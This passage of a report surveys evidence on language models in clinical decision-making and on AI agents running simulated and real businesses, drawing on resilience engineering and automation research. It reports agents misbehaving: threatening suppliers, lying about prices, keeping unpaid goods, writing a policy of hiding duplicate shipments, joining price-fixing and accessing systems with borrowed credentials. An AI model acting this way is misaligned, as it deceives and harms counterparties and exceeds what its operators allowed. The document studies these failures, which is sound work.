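The wording of the escape option also mattered. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Guo and colleagues treat all three as the same cautious act, but a doctor who is certain that all the listed treatments are wrong could reasonably avoid "I don't know". Still, the medical content is identical in all three versions, so a gap this large suggests sensitivity to format.

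The CLEAR results probably overstate the problem, for two reasons. The models in the table had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and reasoning models did best in the earlier study. Guo and colleagues also don't describe having a clinician check the questions. In the earlier study, 32 of the 100 altered questions failed such a check. If a similar share of the CLEAR questions still had a defensible answer on the list, a perfect doctor might score only about 68% on the altered MedQA questions, which is close to GPT-5.2's 65%.

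Mathematics questions avoid most of this ambiguity because their answers are clearly right or wrong. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from mathematics questions, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and penalised wrong choices. Among the questions each model had solved every time in the original format, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. Since the models could solve these questions, the failure lies in the format.

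The subject matter also affects the error rate. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly answered 17% of the unanswerable questions on a reading test and 54% of those in a set of hard medical questions. A model therefore seems more likely to choose a wrong option when it is less sure of the subject.

This weakness affects clinical software that asks a model to choose from a fixed list, such as billing codes or referral clinics. If the list omits the right entry, the model may well choose a wrong one. Free-text questions have no such list, so the altered exams provide less evidence about that use.

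### Rare diseases and missing brains

Rare diseases test the limits of a model's knowledge more directly. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested models on exam questions and case descriptions in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, correctly answered 171 of 172 questions (99.4%) from Spanish specialist-training exams. The case descriptions came mostly from published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and of conditions that resemble them. In 52 cases the list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, and GPT-6 Sol chose it in 40 (76.9%).

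This drop has more than one cause. The exam questions had four or five options, while the cases had between 5 and 18. The wrong options were also diagnoses that other AI systems had given for the same cases, so they were plausible mistakes for an AI to make. When the researchers added "None of the above" to all 70 cases, including 18 in which it was the right choice, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was 61.4%.

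The same study shows how a hidden boundary can appear when a tool moves from one kind of question to another. Jev is a model that chooses from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. On the exam questions, answers that Jev gave a probability of at least 90% were right 98.5% of the time. A hospital might reasonably accept such answers and send the rest to a specialist. On the case descriptions, answers above the same threshold were right only 84.6% of the time, so the error rate among accepted answers would be about ten times as high. That figure of 84.6% rests on just 13 answers, but Jev was overconfident across all the cases, giving its answers an average probability of 66% when only 50% were right.

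*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions that resemble the old story of the car with measles, each containing a familiar cue and a fact that makes the usual response wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which normally raises concern about bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Another involves a blood-pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 responded by recommending that the pressure be measured on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

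The best model scored 52%, while five doctors averaged 66%. The models' answers were also more consistent than their accuracy justified, which is a sign of overconfidence. But the questions were written to exploit a suspected weakness of language models, so the scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in practice. Most of the doctors also got 20 of the 100 questions wrong. The models date from around the end of 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

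A model can be robust to one kind of change in its input and fail under another. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and three other leading models almost always kept to their judgement of which case was most urgent when the researchers altered the story. But when the researchers added contradictory details, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 9 of 40 cases. In five of those nine, the other three models all stayed correct.

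Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, found a similar split in Jev. Relabelling or reordering the options, or asking about each option separately, changed its overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point and reversed only about 6% of its answers. It did well when the evidence was mostly text, but it scored between 21% and 28% on one dataset of numerical measurements, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.5%, so a hospital that tested Jev only by rephrasing questions would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

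### How much should a new fact matter?

Most clinical decisions involve doubt, and an exam with a single correct answer can't measure how well someone handles it. Medical schools use script concordance tests for this purpose. According to *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), these tests examine how people interpret new data in ambiguous situations and score their answers by agreement with a panel of experts.

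A typical question might describe a woman with sudden chest pain and suggest a blood clot in the lung as the diagnosis. It would then add that her left calf is swollen and ask how this changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Experts often disagree slightly, so the usual scoring gives partial credit. If ten experts choose +2 and five choose +1, an answer of +2 earns 1 point and an answer of +1 earns half a point.

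McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, gave ten models 750 questions of this kind and compared them with medical students, trainee doctors and senior doctors. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, and GPT-4o scored 63.9%. The models did roughly as well as students but worse than experienced doctors. Several reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o, the reverse of the result on the altered exam questions. The models also chose the ends of the scale too often and rarely said that a new fact made no difference.

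Part of this gap may come from the answer scale. Expert panels seldom choose the extremes, so a test-taker who sticks to the middle gains marks without reasoning any better, and a model that answers "+2" for any clear increase loses marks. But a tool that treats every new fact as decisive would be a poor adviser when the evidence is mixed, and the models' habit of choosing extreme ratings is consistent with the overconfidence found elsewhere. In the 2026 tests by Du and colleagues, Jev still struggled on script concordance questions.

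Training can improve how models handle uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested five commercial models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on published case reports in which the notes didn't fully support a diagnosis. These models, which are now old, recognised the uncertainty 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for a smaller, specially trained model.

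Models also do worse at the start of a case than at the end. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 standard cases presented in stages. According to Technology Networks, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, but all of them did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses worth testing for. A doctor seeing a new patient has to start with those earlier steps, which exam questions skip.

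### Members of the public

In the studies so far, the researchers wrote the prompts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public write them. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

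Given the full scenario and working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group, which was more likely to name a relevant condition.

The transcripts show where the information went missing.

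| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | about 65–73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

About a quarter of the cases went wrong before the model gave its answer. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. The models also sometimes misinterpreted the information they received. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

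The larger loss came afterwards, when a model had suggested the right condition but the participant did not include it in their answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only around a third of their suggestions were correct. Participants without medical training had little basis for choosing between them, particularly because the models described the right and wrong ones with similar fluency.

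The limit here lies in the conversation, since the same models had enough medical knowledge to name the conditions. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants, and the simulated participants did better than the real ones. A developer who tests a medical chatbot on simulated patients will therefore probably overestimate how well it works with real patients.

The study's participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone who is actually ill knows their own symptoms better but may also be frightened or confused. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, which would reduce the first loss more than the second.

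Symptom checkers, the older rule-based tools, ask a fixed series of questions, so the user doesn't need to know which symptoms matter. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 of them on 45 standard cases. They listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time, far below what language models now achieve when given full descriptions. Their advice on where to seek care was appropriate in 57% of cases overall, 80% of emergencies and 33% of cases that needed no medical care. They often advised seeing a doctor when the patient could have stayed at home.

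Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed later studies of self-triage advice in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople for self-triage decisions*. Accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom checkers. The best rule-based symptom checkers therefore still compete with language models on this narrow task, but someone who picks one at random could get very inaccurate advice.

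The older tools' caution may give them an advantage in emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases written by clinicians. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but its advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. In some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes, it suggested seeing a doctor within a day or two. These cases differed from those in the 2015 study, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A rule that sends everyone with a certain symptom to hospital causes unnecessary visits, but it works just as well when the other details of a case are reassuring.

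### In hospitals and clinics

Studies of real patients have been more favourable, probably in large part because of how these systems get their information. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024, later extended), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Using only what staff had recorded when the patient arrived, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two senior doctors who read the same notes. Raters did not know which answers came from the model.

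This is good evidence that the model's knowledge extends to ordinary, untidy cases. However, a nurse had already questioned the patient and written down what seemed important, which is the step that failed in the Oxford study. The two doctors were also at a disadvantage, because they would normally have seen the patient.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two medical centres in China, in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a summary for the doctor. Consultations were about 29% shorter than in the control group, and both patients and doctors rated communication more highly. The trial didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, but it suggests that the conversational weakness depends on the design, since here the chatbot led the interview and a specialist, not the patient,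 interpreted the result.

The largest study of routine care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. It read the electronic record at set points during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concerns, and red meant a possible serious problem that the clinician should look at before going on, though the clinician made every decision.

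Penda randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without the AI Consult tool, over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 30 visits in 100 had contained an error, a 16% reduction would leave about 25. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

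One reason for caution is that OpenAI supplied the model and its staff helped write the study. Another is that the raters worked from the clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes could make the care look better than it was. But fuller notes alone would hardly explain the improvement in treatment. The benefit also appeared in busy clinics with real patients, with a model that lost 37 points when Bedi and colleagues altered its exam questions.

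AI Consult's role helps explain that contrast. It commented on a plan that a clinician had already made, and did not interrupt when it found nothing wrong. It never had to choose from a list that omitted the right answer, and it did not depend on a patient to decide which symptoms to mention. Clinicians could dismiss its false alarms, so these mistakes took some attention but did not usually reach the patient.

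The tool still needed work to be useful. At first, clinicians who saw the red warnings left about as many unresolved as the comparison group, whose warnings were generated but hidden. Penda then coached its staff, measured their use of the tool and improved how it displayed warnings. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, half the rate in the comparison group. Older rule-based systems have had serious trouble getting doctors to act on their warnings. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, many of them irrelevant to the patient. A language model can read the whole record before it raises a warning, so it has a better chance of raising only relevant ones.

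The Nairobi result is weak evidence about rare diseases, because most primary-care visits are for common complaints such as coughs, fevers and infections. It also does not show whether clinicians would notice a problem that the tool had marked green. Measuring that would require a separate look at visits in which the tool raised no concern and the patient later turned out to be seriously ill.

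## Adaptive capacity in AI agents

AI Consult looked at one visit at a time, and a clinician dealt with whatever happened next. An agent that runs a shop or maintains software for months has to handle later events alone, while prices, suppliers and other people's software change around it. Resilience engineering, a field Woods helped found, studies what a system needs to last under such conditions.

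### Why every system has a boundary

Woods's theory starts from two assumptions, finite resources and changing conditions, which together give every system a boundary. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), a post about his theory on the blog Surfing Complexity, notes that both sound banal, yet designers often ignore them.

In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods adds that this boundary moves and that sooner or later an event falls outside it. He calls such an event a model surprise because it contradicts the system's picture of the world and isn't just an unlikely case within that picture. A system therefore lasts only if it can stretch at its boundary, an ability called graceful extensibility. A lecture abstract from IEEE CSS, a society of control engineers, summarizes this as "viability requires extensibility".

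Woods uses the term capacity for manoeuvre for the range of responses still available to a system. Ongoing events use up this capacity, and the system is saturated when none remains. The risk of saturation depends on how much capacity remains relative to the demands of current and upcoming events. Suppose two hospital wards each have 20 beds and expect 5 admissions tonight. A ward with 12 patients will have 3 beds left, while a ward with 17 will be 2 short. At noon both are caring for their patients equally well, so measuring their current performance would not reveal this difference.

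Woods describes several ways in which graceful extensibility breaks down. A system may use up its responses faster than it can mobilise new ones. Its parts may work at cross-purposes, each reaching its own goal while making the common goal harder to reach. Or it may stay with an approach that the evidence no longer supports, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

The argument applies to any AI system, since no amount of training gives a model unlimited knowledge, memory or computing time. It applies equally to people and hospitals, so it isn't a reason to prefer people to machines. It also doesn't establish how often surprises happen or how serious they are. A program that meets one surprise a decade and needs a restart is bounded in the same sense as a program that meets one a week and injures somebody.

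Some very limited systems have also lasted a long time, including the pocket calculator, which has no graceful extensibility. Woods could reply that the calculator and its user together form the system, and that the user does the adapting. That is fair, but it leaves open whether an agent needs to be able to adapt or can rely on the people around it to do so. The theory gives a reason to look for adaptive capacity in agents, but we need evidence to know how much they have.

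### Four abilities and a vending machine

Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, breaks the capacity down into parts that are easier to look for. According to Hollnagel (2010), a resilient organisation can do four things:

| Ability | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Follow short-term developments and threats, and revise its picture of the risks |
| Anticipate | Look ahead to long-term threats and opportunities |
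| Respond | Act effectively and flexibly in regular and irregular conditions |
| Learn | Understand correctly what happened in the past, and why |

In Hollnagel's view, an organisation that lacks any of these abilities isn't resilient, even if it excels at the others. *RAG*, a chapter on the assessment method built on this list, argues that resilience is something a system does, so counting accidents can't measure it. Hollnagel had organisations in mind, but the list also fits an agent that works for a long time without supervision.

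One family of tests is relevant to all four abilities. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices, and directs a second agent for physical work such as restocking. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula sets daily sales from price, weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically processes about 25 million tokens, or fragments of text. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it can save notes. Each step is easy, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can keep doing easy tasks for a long time.

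### Monitoring

An agent that monitors well compares what happens with what its plan assumed. In 2025, agents often failed to do this when a supplier's email gave a delivery date. They acted as if the goods were in storage on the morning of that date, although the goods might arrive later in the day, and their attempts to restock failed. Waiting a few hours and checking again would have solved the problem.

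In its shortest run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it sent an email addressed to the FBI reporting a cybercrime. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and then emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and finally with one second's. Either agent could have found the information it needed to correct its mistake with a single query.

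Later models made subtler versions of this mistake. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, reports in *Vending-Bench 2* that the leading models of 2026 used tools steadily through a whole simulated year. These agents evidently keep checking on their business, which the 2025 models often stopped doing, but they could still misread what they find.

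### Anticipating

Anticipation means keeping enough in reserve for future needs. In Vending-Bench, cash is most of an agent's capacity for manoeuvre. The starting $500 covers 250 days of fees at $2 a day but only 100 days at $5. When Backlund and Petersson raised the daily fee to $5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, every run ended before day 100. When they removed the fee, sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

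Each model played five times, and one person played once, for five hours. Net worth includes unsold stock.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

The best models beat the person on average but did much worse in their worst runs. Comparing worst runs somewhat favours the person, who played only once and so had only one chance to fail. In its best run, Sonnet tracked average sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. But it also ordered new goods when it could have restocked from storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one finished with more cash than it started with.

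A full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across nine models the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full year and counts only the money in the bank. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average results from September, rounded here to the nearest $100:

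| Developer | Model | Money after one year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These amounts aren't comparable with the 2025 figures, because the scoring changed and the agents now have better tools for notes and reminders. A firmer sign of progress is that the best agents keep the business going all year, whereas in 2025 every model on average stopped selling before its run ended. But according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, roughly four times Astra's result. That figure is calculated from possible daily profit, not from a person playing the game.

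The designers took the new difficulties from experience with real machines, so they are new only to the agent. The test therefore measures how well an agent copes with a known list of disturbances, which is closer to robustness than to Woods's extensibility.

Agents have done worse at running real businesses. Futurism describes a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices in December 2025, where Anthropic's Claude ruined itself financially with purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents invent and run real online businesses. Of 15 businesses it listed in early December 2026, ten had made no sales, and all had lost between $18 and $503. Many new businesses lose money at first, and without a human comparison it is hard to know how much of these losses to blame on the agents.

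### Responding

An agent can deal with a problem only if it has an effective response and uses it in time. Most agents handled simple technical faults well in the Princeton tests. Vending-Bench shows that recovery is harder when the agent is mistaken about its own situation.

In its worst run, o3-mini began writing sentences about using a tool instead of calling it. It continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended, despite an automatic reminder after every message to use its tools. Backlund and Petersson found that agents rarely recovered from such episodes. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, its output mentioned the date on an old delivery email, and it then restocked the vending machine and made some sales.

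Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compared groups of people with groups of agents built on GPT-4. Both played a game in which players pick apples from six shared trees. Apples grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and a tree disappears for good when someone takes its last apple. The researchers added a program that picked apples without restraint. They also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed. Combining the number of removals with these probabilities gave nine levels of difficulty.

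Their resilience score compares each group's results with an undisturbed baseline on four indicators: apples left, trees left, how equally players shared, and how regularly they ate. A score of 1 matches the baseline. The score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators, which gives heavy weight to the weakest. For example, indicators of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an arithmetic mean of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57.

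People scored consistently higher than the agents, and people's scores barely fell as conditions worsened. Without communication, the agents' scores dropped sharply with each increase in difficulty. When the agents could exchange messages, they did well in several moderately difficult conditions, and their scores dropped sharply only when removals were both frequent and large. In a game four times as long with slower regrowth, people still kept about 60% of the trees. The researchers didn't run that version with agents, whose groups had used up all the apples before the shorter game ended.

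The scores partly reflect ordinary play as well as resilience. The researchers used one baseline for all four groups, so a group that conserves apples in calm conditions scores higher even if disruption harms it just as much. This problem doesn't affect the agents' steep decline, which compares them with themselves. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they played from a written description of the game, while people could see it. GPT-4 was also old by December 2025, and newer models might leave the last apple.

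### Learning with fixed weights

A model's weights, the numbers its developer set in training, normally stay the same while people use it. An agent can therefore learn on the job only from text it carries forward, such as its recent history, its notes, or a summary of both. This can work very well within a single task, as it did with Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Notes help only if the agent reads and applies them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never retrieved any of them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had their agents answer 20 questions after each game and store the lessons for the next, but the agents' play didn't hold up any better as the games became harder. Both results come from old models. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, cites newer tests of whether agents turn experience into reusable skills.

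What an agent learns from a failure also matters. Woods points to companies running large computer systems that review every outage without assigning blame. They aim to build general skills because they expect the next failure to be different. An agent's note to check storage again in the afternoon would prevent another delivery mix-up but wouldn't help with a dishonest supplier. A developer can also collect failures and correct them in the next version, but the agent then improves only when the developer releases it.

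An agent's saved notes can preserve bad practices as well as good ones. In the September tests, Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding them from the supplier.

### Erratic and systematic failures

An operator who has to plan for an agent's failures needs to know whether they follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, divided errors on long tasks into two parts:

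error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Suppose two agents write code that must pass 20 automatic tests. Agent A passes the same 10 every time, so its failures are predictable, its errors are pure bias, and its incoherence is 0. Agent B also passes 10 on average, but it passes each test in half of its runs, so its failures are unpredictable. Its average error per test is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias squared and 0.25 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

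Hägele and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models at least 30 times per question on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer attempts, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second result was less clear.

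"The Hot Mess of AI" predicts that the failures of capable agents will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That prediction goes somewhat beyond the data. An attempt may run long because the model has already gone wrong, so length may not cause the incoherence. The method also measures outcomes, so an agent that consistently pursued one bad aim in different ways could still count as incoherent.

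Systematic and unpredictable failures can also occur together. The Vending-Bench breakdowns of 2025 usually began with the same misreading of a delivery date, a systematic error that a designer could fix. The agents then reacted in different ways, from appealing to the FBI to sending 1,300 messages without a tool call, and nobody could have written a rule for each.

### Getting past an obstacle without permission

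When rule-based automation meets an obstacle its rules don't cover, it usually stops or repeats itself. An agent may look for a way around the obstacle. If it lacks access to a customer's file, it might use a colleague's password that it finds in an old email. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission.

An AI agent can take its goal literally but find new ways to reach it, such as using a borrowed password without authorization. Older automation rarely failed this way because it also followed its prescribed methods literally. Woods's account of graceful extensibility, in which a system finds new resources and new ways of working, describes the agent's behavior quite well. A hospital that borrows nurses from another ward also extends its capacity this way, but it has the authority to do so.

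Andon Labs found milder examples in its September tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had deliberately made the statement up.

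These results come from a simulation in which the agents' instructions said that only the final bank balance counted. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying to suppliers, so dishonesty wasn't necessary for success. A real company would add rules, and the agents might follow them, but a list of prohibitions covers only the misconduct someone anticipated. The same weakness made expert systems brittle.

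A company could let an agent improvise freely where mistakes are easy to undo, and require it to ask before it spends money, uses someone else's credentials or makes a promise. Forbidding all improvisation would remove the reason for using an agent. But every request takes a person's time, and the staff who answer can get more requests than they can handle, as Waymo's did when the traffic lights went out.

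### Coordination as the design problem

Woods (2025) argues in the slide deck *Risks Out-of-Control* that software agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to more capable machines, and that greater capability makes the consequences larger. This can be true even if more capable agents don't misbehave more often. Suppose an agent that approves $50 refunds goes wrong once in 1,000 cases, at an average cost of 5 cents per case. Its successor goes wrong once in 10,000 cases, but the company lets it sign contracts worth $50,000. The average cost is now $5 per case, a hundred times as much, even though the agent is ten times as reliable. Most of that increase comes from the authority the company gave the agent, so the company can limit it.

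Woods argues that modern systems consist of many layers run by different people and programs, so their problems are coordination problems. His example is the failure of Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one layer cut off critical services for many seemingly unrelated organisations. He also cites a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, one automated system hid another's faulty behaviour, or compensated for it until the aircraft was in a state that was harder for the crew to recover from. A company that uses one agent to correct another's work could create the same problem.

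*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the gains from several specialised agents outweigh the extra failures from miscoordination. Concentrating the work in one highly capable agent is also risky, because that agent needs wide access. People have trouble coordinating with agents too. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go.

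Woods's remedies include displays that show what each agent will do next and tests that interrupt agents and people in the middle of shared work to see how well they recover together. Most of the evidence on agents so far comes from tests of a single agent or of agents alone, so little is known about how groups of people and agents would cope. Better coordination among agents wouldn't be enough by itself. When Andon Labs had agents run competing machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements with its rivals in all six of its games.

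## People as the adaptive reserve

Companies that let an agent work alone usually plan for a person to take over when it fails. The people in that role are an adaptive reserve, because they can improvise when the designed system meets something it can't handle. The argument for keeping them has four premises:

1. Sooner or later, any deployed system meets a situation that nobody foresaw.
2. The AI won't always cope with it.
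3. People can cope with at least some of the situations that defeat the AI.
4. When this happens, people will notice in time, and there will be enough of them, with enough skill, to step in.

The evidence on driving, medicine and simulated shops supports the first two. The third holds often enough to matter, although there are some surprises that nobody can handle. The fourth, which combines several claims about people, is the weakest.

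### People who already fill the gaps

The best evidence for a reserve comes from people who already act as one. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods builds on his point that systems are more brittle than their owners realise. He repeatedly finds that these systems fail less often than their design would suggest, because some people in some roles adapt to make up for the shortfalls.

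If Woods is right, a company's failure records can make its software look more reliable than it is. Suppose software handles 10,000 orders a month and gets 50 wrong, and the warehouse staff notice and fix 45 of them. The company records only five failures. If a manager concludes that the staff are no longer needed and removes them, failures will rise tenfold, although the software hasn't changed.

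The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly writes in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges". A search engine's user picks the useful result from a list, and a robot vacuum cleaner's owner lifts it out of trouble. Companies sometimes hide these people. Brooks writes that a large online retailer's checkout-free shops needed remote staff to watch an hour or more of video per customer, and that remote helpers assisted San Francisco's robotaxis every couple of minutes, though the robotaxi figure is probably out of date. He also claims that language models cannot reason at all, which is hard to reconcile with their recent results on unfamiliar games, but his point about people doesn't depend on that claim.

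Many of these people are closely involved in the task. The person searching wants the answer, and the owner can see the vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa. Someone who waits for an alarm is less involved.

### Why taking over is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Bainbridge, is the classic account of that position. It is mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that watching makes people worse at taking over.

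One reason is that skill fades. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. After years of only watching, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner. He may also not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or his own mistake. Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

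Another reason is that a person needs time to understand the current situation. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so asking operators to watch more carefully doesn't solve the problem. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

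Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can bring it under control. An agent that works around a series of small problems could hide a larger one in the same way.

Some of this applies less to office work, because an operator can delay a refund to think but can't pause a chemical reaction. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Handover should therefore be easier for many of the tasks companies give to agents, provided the agent stops and somebody knows it has.

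### Better automation and worse takeovers

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what it means), calls the general problem the automation conundrum. According to *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Her slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, list several causes: people pay less attention to a system they trust, automation changes the information they receive, and they take in less when they watch than when they act.

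Despite the conundrum, better automation can still make a system safer overall. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its operators catch 90 of the failures, leaving 10 accidents. An improved version fails 10 times a year, but its operators have grown used to it and catch only five. The number of accidents has halved, so the improvement was worth making. But planners who still assumed a 90% catch rate would have expected one accident instead of five.

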